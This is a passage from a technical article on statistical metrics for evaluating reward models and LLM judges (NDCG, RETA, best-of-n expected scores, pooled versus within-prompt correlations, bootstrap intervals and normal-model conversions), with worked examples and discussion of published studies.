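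DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(1 + dᵢ).

NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the gold ranking, so a perfect ranking gets 1. The discounts for the five positions are 1, 1.58, 2, 2.32 and 2.58.

Wen and colleagues base the gains on gold ranks. With five responses, gains run from 4 for the best to 0 for the worst. T's order is B, A, C, D, E, so its sum is 3/1 + 4/1.58 + 2/2 + 1/2.32 + 0 = 6.95. The gold order gives 7.32, so T's NDCG is 6.95/7.32 = 0.95.

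The formula in their appendix doesn't work as written. It gives each response a gain of R* − 1 and a discount of log₂(N − R + 1), where R* is its gold rank, R is its rank from the reward model and N is the number of responses. For the best response to have the largest gain, the best rank must be N. But then the discount for the reward model's top response is log₂(1) = 0, and the formula divides by zero. If the best rank is 1 instead, the best response has no gain, and the formula still divides by zero for the response the reward model ranks last.

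Replacing the +1 in the discount with +2 fixes the problem if N is the best rank. This gives the same discount as log₂(1 + d), which Moffat calls the "Microsoft" version. He explains that the original 2002 version used the logarithm of the position itself but left the first few positions undiscounted, which also avoids dividing by zero. Wen and colleagues report ordinary numbers for NDCG, so their code presumably differs from the printed formula. Their formula for mean reciprocal rank has a similar error, because it treats high rank numbers as good when finding the reward model's pick but low ones as good when taking the reciprocal. Their description in words is clear.

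| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| P | 0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Guessing (average) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.81 |

Guessing gets an NDCG of 0.81 on average, and even the exact reverse of the gold ranking gets 0.61, so the five values here are less impressive than they look. Wen and colleagues describe NDCG as a smooth version of mean reciprocal rank, but it can be higher for a model that gets the top choice wrong. T puts the best response second and has a higher NDCG than R, which puts it first, because R's errors further down the ranking together lower its score more.

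Using the gold scores as gains would preserve the gaps between responses, but the result would depend on the zero point of the gold scale. P would get 0.90 with the gold scores in the example, but 0.99 for the same ranking if every gold score were 100 points higher. Gold scores from a reward model have no meaningful zero point, so rank-based gains are safer for them.

### Averaging over the top share

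A measure based on a single pick is noisy. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that grading a reward model on its second choice instead of its first could give a substantially different result. The paper proposes RETA (short for "reliability at η"), which averages over a share η of the responses, such as the top 10%. For each prompt, it averages the gold scores of the responses that the reward model ranks in the top share and divides by the average gold score of all responses. RETA is the average of this ratio over prompts. A value of 1 means that the reward model does no better than choosing at random, and a value of 1.2 means that its top responses score 20% above average. Plotting RETA for different values of η also shows whether quality drops among the responses that the reward model ranks highest.

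With η at 40%, RETA would use the top two of the five responses in the running example. T and L both have A and B in their top two, with an average gold score of 8.5, so both get 8.5/6 = 1.42. P and Q have B and C and get 1.08. R has A and E and gets 1, the same as choosing at random, even though it ranks the best response first.

Real tests need many more responses. Chen and colleagues chose 100 varied prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and generated 256 responses to each with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They averaged ten GPT-4 scores for each response to reduce noise. The scoring cost about $200 and doesn't need to be repeated to test more reward models on the same responses. To estimate RETA, they repeatedly drew random subsets of about 120 to 200 of the 256 responses. Larger subsets locate the top share more accurately, but smaller ones allow more variation between draws,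 so Chen and colleagues averaged over the range of sizes.

RETA's ratio requires gold scores with a meaningful zero, which GPT-4's positive ratings at least approximate. If every gold score in the running example were 94 points higher, T's RETA would fall from 1.42 to 1.03, even though T's ranking would not change. Subtracting the average instead of dividing by it would avoid this dependence on the zero point.

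The top share is also not quite what best-of-n returns. The best of ten random responses falls in the reward model's top 10% only about 65% of the time. If a prompt has N gold-scored responses and N is larger than n, it is possible to average over every subset of n responses, which reduces the noise and still measures best-of-n itself. The response that the reward model ranks in position k is the pick in a share

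C(N − k, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these shares gives the expected result of best-of-n. Wen and colleagues use an unbiased estimator of this kind for their best-of-n curves.

For best-of-2 with the five responses in the example, the weights from first to fourth position are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last-place response is never picked. T's picks have an average gold score of 7.5, close to the 7.8 of a perfect ranking. R's average is 6.2, barely above the 6 that random choice would give.

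## Averaging over prompts

The measures described so far score a reward model on one prompt, but a test set may have hundreds or thousands. There are several ways to get one number for the whole set, and this choice can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Gao and colleagues compared correlation measures for text evaluation by pairing Pearson, Spearman and Kendall with four ways of grouping the scores. On a dataset of summaries, no two of the 12 combinations ranked 32 automatic evaluators in the same order, and changing the grouping altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient did.

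### Four ways to group the scores

Let xₚᵢ be the gold score of response i to prompt p, and yₚᵢ the reward model's score for it. There are P prompts, xₚ and yₚ are the lists of scores for prompt p, and c is any correlation coefficient. The per-prompt average is

(1/P) Σₚ c(xₚ, yₚ).

The pooled correlation ignores which prompt a response belongs to and computes c once, over all the xₚᵢ and yₚᵢ together.

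The correlation of system averages needs responses from the same language models, or systems, on every prompt. It first averages each system's scores over the prompts,

x̄ᵢ = (1/P) Σₚ xₚᵢ and ȳᵢ = (1/P) Σₚ yₚᵢ,

and then computes c over the systems, with one pair of averages for each. The fourth grouping takes one system at a time, correlates its scores across prompts and averages the results over systems. It measures whether the reward model can tell which prompts a language model answered well.

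Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so the per-prompt average is the appropriate one. System averages are suited to ranking whole language models, which Frick and colleagues also test. Correlations computed over different groupings aren't comparable, even if they have the same name. Deutsch and colleagues note that when WMT graded scorers on individual translations, it usually averaged over source texts, but it used a pooled correlation in 2021 and three different groupings in 2022.

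System averages tend to give the highest correlations because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score is the gold score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3. Across single responses, the Pearson correlation is 1/√10, or 0.32. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging over 1,000 prompts shrinks the error's standard deviation to 0.09, and the correlation between system averages is about 0.95.

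*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that in translation research, BLEU, an old scorer based on word overlap, had correlations above 0.9 with human ratings for system averages but below 0.5 for single sentences. Even the high figures can depend on a few very bad systems. According to *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), leading scorers' correlations were as high as 0.9 over all the systems in a WMT competition but much lower over the few best, and some were negative over the best four.

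### A high correlation from reversed rankings

Suppose a test has two prompts with three responses each, and a reward model ranks the responses to both prompts in exactly reverse order.

| Prompt | Gold scores | Reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

Every coefficient averages −1 across the prompts. To compute Pearson on the pooled responses, note that both sets of scores average 5. The products of the deviations sum to 8 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 8 = 50, and the squared deviations sum to 58 for each set, so r = 50/58 = 0.86. The pooled correlation is high because the reward model gives higher scores to the prompt with better responses, but best-of-3 would return the worst response for both prompts.

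A model can also rank each prompt's responses perfectly and have a negative pooled correlation. If it scored the first prompt's responses 3, 2 and 1 and the second's 9, 8 and 7, its pooled correlation would be −0.86. Preference pairs are unaffected by adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, so they can't distinguish this model from one with perfect scores.

Pearson's formula splits the pooled correlation into two parts. Let B be the share of the variance that lies between prompts, and W = 1 − B the share within prompts. If every prompt has the same number of responses, then

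r_pooled = √(B_gold · B_model) · r_between + √(W_gold · W_model) · r_within.

Here r_between is the correlation between the prompts' average scores, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. In the example, 54/58 of the variance is between prompts, r_between is 1 and r_within is −1, so the formula gives 54/58 − 4/58 = 0.86.

The pooled Spearman and Kendall coefficients are lower here, at 0.54 and 0.2. On a large test, a pooled Kendall's tau becomes almost useless because it counts every pair of responses, and nearly all the pairs come from different prompts. With 5,000 prompts and four responses each, only about one pair in 6,700 compares two responses to the same prompt.

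The within-prompt correlation in the formula isn't quite the per-prompt average. It is a weighted sum of the prompts' separate Pearson correlations, in which each prompt's weight is proportional to the product of its two standard deviations. Prompts with widely spread scores therefore count more. If every prompt has the same number of responses, r_within is also identical to the correlation of score differences that Dilanni and Deutsch propose. For a prompt with n responses,

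Σᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) = 2n Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ),

and the factor 2n appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

### A judge tested on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured how far the two kinds of correlation differ in practice. The test used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. All the responses came from Llama models, and three of the four came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the responses were often close in quality. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and the gold scores were ratings between 0 and 1 published with the responses.

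| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled Pearson | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt Pearson | 0.27 |
| Average tau-b per prompt | 0.26 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of about 25%, so a judge with a respectable pooled correlation was only a little better than chance at finding the best response.

The gap arises because most of the variance in the scores was between prompts. Landesberg found that this share was 81% for the gold scores and 74% for the judge's scores. By the formula above, agreement within prompts therefore contributes only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47, and agreement on the prompts' average levels contributes the other 0.41. Even if the judge's scores had been perfectly negatively correlated with the gold scores within each prompt, the pooled correlation would still have been about 0.19.

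The pooled and within-prompt correlations should differ less when less of the gold variance is between prompts. On 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 responses marked right or wrong, 30% of the gold variance was between prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

Recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation r if the judge and gold scores followed a joint normal distribution with no ties, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with judge score s would then have an expected gold score of r·s, so the judge's pick would have an expected gold score of r times the expected highest judge score. Since the expected highest judge score equals the expected highest gold score, recovery would be 27%. The actual recovery was 21%.

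Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties, since the judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. The judge used only about 20 different values, but this may not be the main cause. In a simulation in the same paper, rounding scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The high rate of ties suggests that the judge gave most responses one of just a few values.

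Asking the judge to compare two responses directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. When the separate scores had tied but the gold scores differed, the judge chose the better response in 78.5% of direct comparisons. The judge could evidently distinguish between many responses that it had scored equally.

The gain did not appear in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, where the judge compared all six pairs. For GPT-4.1-mini, recovery on 100 prompts was 26% with separate scores and 12% with comparisons. For GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 80% and 69%. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests are small, and GPT-5's 80% is hard to reconcile with its 21% on the main test.

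Grouping by prompt doesn't stop easy test items from inflating the scores. The data also included one deliberately bad response per prompt. When Landesberg added it, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and recovery, which uses only comparisons within a prompt, rose from 21% to 67%. The judge was no better at separating the other four responses.

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts.

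| Judge | Pooled Pearson | Within-prompt Pearson | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation overstated how good every judge was. But it ranked the five in the same order as recovery did, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. With five judges, this could easily be luck. Still, the table shows that a pooled correlation can misstate how good judges are but rank them sensibly, if judges that are better at one task are usually better at the other.

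Recalibration provides stronger evidence against relying on the pooled correlation. Landesberg fitted an increasing curve that converted each judge's scores to the gold scale. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, as expected, because an increasing curve never reverses the order of two responses.

### When the level of a prompt matters

Data selection compares responses to different prompts, since a developer may keep the best 30% of a large collection or everything above a fixed score. The level of each prompt's scores then affects which responses are kept, and an average of metrics computed within each prompt can't measure that effect.

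Modrzejewski and Radzikowski showed that the per-prompt measure can favour the wrong model for this purpose. They trained small reward models on human ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. For one prompt, let eᵢ be the difference between the reward model's score and the rating of response i, and let ē be the average difference. The usual squared error splits into two terms:

(1/n) Σeᵢ² = (1/n) Σ(eᵢ − ē)² + ē².

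The first term measures differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second measures the prompt's average rating. One group of models trained on both terms, and a second trained on only the first. For a third group, the second term used the average rating of a different prompt. The training set-up was otherwise the same.

On 1,123 new prompts, the larger models trained without the second term had the highest pairwise accuracy within prompts, 76.1% compared with 75.3% for the models trained on both terms. But the 30% of responses they selected had an average rating of 3.23 on the scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.35 for the models trained on both. Selecting at random would have given 2.85, and selecting by the ratings themselves 3.81. The advantage of training on both terms appeared in all five pairs of training runs, and again with a smaller network.

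They also separated errors in ranking responses within a prompt from errors in comparing responses across prompts, using six existing reward models. If a model kept its own ranking within every prompt, but someone who knew the human ratings decided how many of its top responses to take from each prompt, the selected set's average rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06, so most of the potential gain was in choosing the right prompts to draw from. The first figure is probably too high, because each response had only one rater, whose random errors this ideal selection also exploits.

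These results support testing on the selection itself more than they support using the pooled correlation. Applying a curve to all scores can change the pooled Pearson correlation without changing which responses are selected, and errors among responses far below the cutoff lower the correlation but don't affect the selection. A fixed score threshold is even harder to get right. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of one dataset kept 26 to 35% on the other half, but 46 to 60% on a second dataset.

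Whether better selection leads to a better language model remains open. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data selected with the raw scores and on data selected after subtracting each prompt's level from the scores. They found no difference between the policies, but their evaluation was not sensitive enough to show that the two were equally good.

### Stable measures and suitable ones

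A grouping or coefficient can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the pooled Pearson correlation ranked first among all 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient.

| Grouping | p-value, Pearson | p-value, Kendall | Consistency, Pearson | Consistency, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| Per-prompt average | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.768 | 0.739 |
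| One system at a time | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.653 | 0.618 |
| System averages | 0.136 | 0.381 | 0.698 | 0.486 |

Lower p-values mean clearer separation of evaluators, and consistency is Kendall's tau between their rankings on two halves of the data. System averages do worst with Kendall, which is unsurprising because most of the datasets had 5 to 16 systems, so the coefficient was calculated from few points.

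The pooled Pearson correlation is barely more consistent than the per-prompt average (0.774 against 0.768), and its lower p-value may be partly an artefact. Gao and colleagues estimated how large a difference could arise by chance by randomly swapping two evaluators' scores one text at a time. If an evaluator scores all the responses to some prompts too high, those errors are correlated, and swapping them separately underestimates how large chance differences can be. Pooled correlations are the most susceptible to this problem because they include differences in average score between prompts.

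Even without the artefact, a pooled correlation would often be stable because many responses share the same prompt level and the levels are easy to predict. In Dilanni and Deutsch's example from the 2024 English-to-German translations, two of the "sentinel" scorers had no access to the translation. One used only the original text and the other only a reference translation, so each gave every system's translation of a text the same score. Pooled Pearson correlation ranked them 13th and 15th of 26, with the original-text scorer ahead of 12 scorers that used the translation. The per-text average and the correlation of differences put both in last place, with a score of zero.

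A reward model that used only the prompt could do well in the same way. It might learn that people rate answers about tax law low and jokes high, perhaps very consistently. More data would make its pooled correlation more precise without making the model any better at choosing between two jokes. Perrella and colleagues, who built the sentinels, worry that leading translation scorers may also rely on spurious correlations in their training data.

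Dilanni and Deutsch confirmed the cause by adding a random constant to all the scores for each text. Of the four measures they compared, only the pooled Pearson correlation fell.

### How much chance contributes

Averaging over prompts also makes these coefficients precise enough to use. On one prompt with five untied responses, a reward model that ranks at random gets a tau with a standard deviation of 0.41. This can be derived by adding the responses to the reward model's ranking one at a time, in gold order. The kth response is equally likely to land in any of k places, so the number of discordant pairs it forms with the earlier responses is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to k − 1. This number has variance (k² − 1)/12, and summing over k from 1 to 5 gives 50/12. Tau equals 1 − 2N₋/10, where N₋ is the total number of discordant pairs, so its variance is (4/100) × 50/12 = 1/6.

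If one set of ranks is in random order, Spearman's ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.5 for five responses. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two sets of ranks, measured from their average, with the bᵢ in random order. Then ρ = Σaᵢbᵢ/S, where S is the sum of squares of either set. Each bᵢ has variance S/n, and any two have covariance −S/[n(n − 1)] because the bᵢ sum to zero. The variance of Σaᵢbᵢ is therefore S²/n + S²/[n(n − 1)] = S²/(n − 1), and dividing by S² gives 1/(n − 1). The same argument works for Pearson when the scores are in random order, whatever their spacing.

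Averaging over P independent prompts divides the standard deviation by √P.

| Prompts | Tau | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Spearman's larger standard deviation doesn't make it less able to detect a good reward model, because Spearman values are usually further from zero as well.

These figures apply to guessing. For a real reward model, the standard error of the average is s/√P, where s is the standard deviation of the model's coefficients across prompts and P is the number of prompts. The value of s reflects both chance in which responses are in the test and real differences in how hard the prompts are. If a model has an average tau of 0.40 over 400 prompts and s is 0.45, the standard error is 0.0225 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.44.

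Using more responses per prompt reduces only the chance variance of tau within each prompt. Going from five responses to ten cuts it by a factor of 2.7. Only more prompts reduce the effect of variation between prompts. If a reward model is good at mathematics and bad at poetry, for example, its average tau depends on how many poetry prompts the test happens to include, however many responses each prompt has.

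### Resampling whole prompts

Treating every response or pair as a separate observation makes confidence intervals too narrow. Five responses give ten pairs, but the pairs overlap, so treating them as independent would make a random guesser's standard error 23% too small. With nine responses, it would be 37% too small.

The problem is worse for pooled correlations. If the gold scores and the model's scores were unrelated, the shared prompt levels would multiply the variance of the pooled correlation by about 1 + (n − 1)·B_gold·B_model. With four responses and the variance shares that Landesberg found, this factor is 2.8, so the true standard error is about 1.7 times what the usual formula gives.

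The bootstrap gives an interval without a special formula. It draws P prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, keeps all the responses to each, and computes the measure on this new set. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Landesberg used 1,000 repetitions and got an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for the within-prompt correlation. For data selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also repeated the selection in each new set, because whether a response makes the top 30% depends on the other prompts.

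Resampling prompts doesn't account for random variation between training runs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained reward models with the same settings, the new versions ordered 15 to 19% of within-prompt pairs differently. They therefore resampled training runs as well as prompts when comparing their training methods.

Two reward models should be tested on the same prompts, and each bootstrap sample should include the same prompts for both. Suppose one model has an average tau of 0.40 over 400 prompts and another has 0.45, each with a standard deviation of 0.45 across prompts. Their 95% intervals overlap. But both models will probably do well on easy prompts and badly on hard ones, which makes their tau values correlated. If the correlation is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.020, compared with 0.032 if each model had a separate set of prompts. The 95% interval for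 the difference then runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, which is fairly good evidence that the second model is better.

### The weight of each prompt

A prompt with more responses gives more information, but the increase is smaller than the increase in pairs. If a model ranks responses at random, the variance of tau is 0.241 for a prompt with four responses and 0.071 for one with nine, so the longer ranking gives about 3.4 times as much information. Equal weight per prompt ignores this difference, and equal weight per pair exaggerates it by counting the nine-response prompt six times as much.

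Weighting by information would give the most precise average if the reward model were equally good on every prompt. If its true tau varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.4, the best ratio of weights falls to about 1.7, because extra responses to one prompt provide no information about the others.

How much each prompt counts usually matters more than precision. Best-of-n selects one response per prompt, so weighting prompts equally measures the average quality of those choices. The number of responses per prompt typically reflects how the dataset was built, so there is little reason to weight prompts by it. If some kinds of prompt are much more common in actual use than in the test, weighting each kind by its share of use makes more sense.

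When the gold scores only mark responses as right or wrong, weighting by pairs makes the average depend mostly on prompts of medium difficulty, even if every prompt has the same number of responses. A prompt with 16 right responses out of 32 has 256 pairs with a gold order, and one with two right responses has 60.

Recovery involves a similar choice. Suppose a reward model gains 1 point out of a possible 4 on one prompt, and 0.1 out of a possible 0.1 on another. Its recovery is 25% on the first and 100% on the second, for an average of 62.5%. Landesberg instead divides the total gain by the total possible gain, which gives 1.1/4.1, or 27%. This method gives little weight to prompts where little gain is possible, and it stays defined when some prompts have no possible gain. But it requires a given difference in gold scores to mean the same thing on every prompt, while averaging the separate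 percentages does not.

Per-prompt Pearson correlations have the same weakness as the separate recovery values. Dilanni and Deutsch describe a text whose translations are all perfect except one, which has a trivial error. That error is the only source of variation in the gold scores, so a scorer's correlation on the text depends entirely on detecting it. The result still counts as much as one for a text with serious errors. The within-prompt correlation based on centred scores gives a text with only a trivial error almost no weight.

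### Why Fisher's z fails

Statisticians often average correlations after applying a transform due to R. A. Fisher,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

and then convert the average back to a correlation. For normally distributed data, z has a variance of about 1/(n − 3) whatever the true correlation is, whereas r itself varies less when the true correlation is close to 1.

If r is 1, the formula divides by zero and z is infinite. One such prompt makes the average infinite, and if another prompt scores −1, the average is undefined. Scores of exactly 1 or −1 are rare for a Pearson correlation over many points, but common for rank coefficients on short lists. A model that ranks at random orders five responses perfectly on one prompt in 120 on average, so it has a 57% chance of at least one perfect score on 100 prompts. With two responses, every untied prompt scores 1 or −1.

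Replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number gives a finite result, but the result depends on which number is chosen. Suppose nine prompts have a Spearman coefficient of 0.5 and a tenth has a coefficient of 1.

| Value used in place of 1 | Average after converting back |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 0.70 |
| 0.999999 | 0.84 |

The plain average, 0.55, needs no such choice, and resampling prompts gives an interval for it without assuming normal distributions. For tau without ties, the average also keeps its direct link to pairwise accuracy. Fisher's transform still works for a single correlation over independent points, but the responses in a pooled correlation aren't independent, so the transform's standard error would be too small there as well.

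## What each metric rewards

A reward model can do best on one metric and worst on another. In the running example, model R has a perfect reciprocal rank and the lowest tau of the five models. Such disagreements can occur only with at least three responses per prompt.

### From two responses to five

With two untied responses, Pearson, Spearman and tau are either 1 or −1. Recovery is also 1 or −1, because the average gold score lies halfway between the two gold scores. Reciprocal rank is 1 or 1/2. If the reward model orders a fraction *a* of the pairs correctly, its average correlation and recovery are both 2*a* − 1, and its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + *a*)/2. All these averages increase with *a*, so they rank any set of reward models in the same order.

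*Personalized RewardBench* has one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. The highest accuracy in its main results is 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash reached on questions about lifestyle. That is equivalent to an average tau of 0.52 or a mean reciprocal rank of 0.88, so the same result can sound mediocre or excellent depending on the metric.

With three responses, swapping the top two or the bottom two gives a tau of 1/3 and a Spearman of 1/2, but the reciprocal rank is 1/2 when the top two are swapped and 1 when the bottom two are. Average tau and average Spearman can also put two reward models in different orders. A model that swaps two adjacent responses on every prompt averages 0.33 on tau and 0.5 on Spearman. A model that ranks the responses perfectly on seven prompts in ten and reverses them on the other three averages 0.4 on both, so it scores higher than the first model on tau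 but lower on Spearman.

On a single prompt with no ties, one ranking can have a higher tau but a lower Spearman correlation than another only if there are at least five responses. For four responses, checking all 24 orderings shows that more discordant pairs always mean a lower Spearman correlation.

### Where the five models disagree

| Model | Tau | Spearman | Pearson | Reciprocal rank | Recovery |
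|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| L | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| R | −0.2 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1/3 | 0 |

Tau puts P ahead of Q, while Spearman and Pearson put Q ahead of P. A general formula due to the statistician H. E. Daniels shows why. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, use it to write all three coefficients as

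Σaᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σaᵢⱼ² · Σbᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over pairs of responses, aᵢⱼ describes the gold gap between responses i and j, and bᵢⱼ describes the reward model's gap. Using score gaps gives Pearson, using rank gaps gives Spearman, and using only the signs of the gaps gives tau. Concordant pairs add to the numerator and discordant pairs subtract from it.

| Coefficient | P's numerator | Q's numerator | Denominator |
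|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 7 − 3 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 10 |
| Spearman | 30 − 10 = 20 | 32 − 7 = 25 | 50 |
| Pearson | 52 − 22 = 30 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 92.2 |

A's gold score is three points higher than B's, but P scores B three points above A, so this pair subtracts 9 from P's Pearson numerator. Q scores B only one point above A, so the pair subtracts 3 from Q's.

There is a limit to how far tau and Spearman can diverge. Without ties, they always satisfy

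−1 ≤ [3nτ − 2(n + 1)ρ]/(n − 2) ≤ 1.

(Xu and colleagues print n + 2 where the first n should be, which would rule out two identical rankings.) With five responses, a tau of 0.2 allows a Spearman between 0 and 0.5, so Q has the highest Spearman possible for its tau. For very long rankings, Xu and colleagues' limits allow a Spearman anywhere from 0.25 to 0.875 when tau is 0.5.

Pearson and Spearman rank the five models in the same order, but they can disagree. Suppose one model reverses the order of B, C and D, another swaps A with B and D with E, and both give evenly spaced scores. Spearman is higher for the second model (0.8 against 0.6) because it moves no response more than one place, while the first moves B and D two places each. Pearson is higher for the first (0.76 against 0.65) because B, C and D have similar gold scores, so reversing them lowers the correlation only slightly.

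The metrics differ most in how they rank T and R. T has a much higher tau, but R has a higher reciprocal rank because the four pairs it orders correctly are the ones that include A, the best response. Which model is better for best-of-n depends on n. The table shows the expected gold score of the response each model picks when the n responses are a random subset of the five.

| n | T | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
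| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

T is better than R up to n = 3 and worse from n = 4. T's result peaks at n = 3 because larger subsets are more likely to contain both A and B, in which case T picks B.

In the n = 2 row, the best-of-2 weights fall in equal steps from 0.4 for first position to 0 for last, so the gain over an average response is proportional to the covariance between the gold scores and the model's ranks. Because the five models' scores are evenly spaced, their Pearson correlations are also proportional to this gain. The gains are 1.5 for T and L, 0.7 for Q, 0.6 for P and 0.2 for R, the same order as in the Pearson column. Recovery on all five responses corresponds to the n = 5 row. Pearson on evenly spaced scores and recovery therefore both measure success at best-of-n selection, for the smallest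 and largest values of n respectively.

### Conversions for normally distributed scores

The metrics disagree when errors fall in particular places. Each metric determines the others if errors are spread evenly, in the sense that the gold scores and the reward model's scores for a prompt's responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The results below don't depend on the scores' units, so we can give both sets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

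Take two responses at random. Let g be the difference between their gold scores and m the difference between their reward model scores, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. These differences also have correlation r, so

m = r·g + √(1 − r²)·h,

where h is a standard normal variable independent of g. Plot g and h as a point on a plane. Because they are independent and equally spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The gold standard prefers the first response on one side of the line g = 0, and the reward model prefers it on one side of the line m = 0. The angle between these lines is arccos(r). The two preferences differ only inside two opposite wedges, each with that angle, which together take up 2·arccos(r) out of a full circle of 2π. This gives

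accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π,

and, since tau is twice the accuracy minus one,

τ = (2/π)·arcsin(r).

The geometric result behind these formulas usually goes by the name of Sheppard's theorem, although Xu and colleagues note that Stieltjes proposed it earlier.

In this model, recovery equals r, which is why the predicted recovery for Landesberg's judge was 27%. This equality holds for every n if recovery means total gain over many prompts divided by total possible gain. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) uses the same identity in a proof about programs that repeatedly choose among options with uncertain rewards.

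If r is 0.707, the angle is 45 degrees. The reward model's pairwise accuracy is then 75% and its tau is 0.5, but it recovers 71% of the possible gain.

| r and recovery | Accuracy | Tau | Spearman, five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.707 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The Spearman column comes from a formula for the expected value over n responses, which Xu and colleagues credit to Moran:

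[6/(π(n + 1))]·[arcsin(r) + (n − 2)·arcsin(r/2)].

At n = 2 this equals the formula for tau. At r = 0.707 it gives 0.60 for five responses and approaches 0.69 as the number of responses grows, so average Spearman values can't be compared directly between tests with different numbers of responses per prompt. Neither can average Pearson values. When r is 0.707, Pearson averages about 0.66 over prompts with five responses. Expected tau doesn't depend on n.

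The conversions also show that a given gain in accuracy raises recovery more for a poor reward model than for a good one. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy raises recovery from 0 to 0.31, while going from 85% to 95% raises it from 0.89 to 0.99.

The formula r = sin(πτ/2) estimates Pearson's r from Kendall's tau. It is best to average tau across prompts before converting, because tau is noisy on a prompt with few responses and the sine curve flattens near its ends. With five responses per prompt and an r of 0.707, converting before averaging would give an estimate about 0.1 too low, according to an approximation by Xu and colleagues.

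In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues use the same normal model. They treat the reward model's score as the gold score plus independent normal noise, and express accuracy as an integral that they solve numerically because they consider it too complex to solve analytically. It has a simple closed form. If the gold scores have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, then r = s/√(s² + e²), and

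accuracy = 1 − arctan(e/s)/π.

Noise as large as the variation in gold scores gives 75%.

They compare accuracy with a measure of overoptimisation, the optimised policy's gold reward divided by its score from the reward model. In the normal model this ratio is s²/(s² + e²), which is r² rather than r. At 75% accuracy it is 0.5, while recovery is 0.71. The ratio is lower because its denominator is the inflated gain in reward-model score instead of the best gain available.

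In the best-of-n experiments by Wen and colleagues, some reward models were far from the predicted curve. They suggest that these models had errors other than independent noise. Scaling may also have contributed, because Wen and colleagues normalised the scores before estimating the ratio. If that gave both sets the same standard deviation, the expected ratio would be r instead of r².

### When the conversions fail

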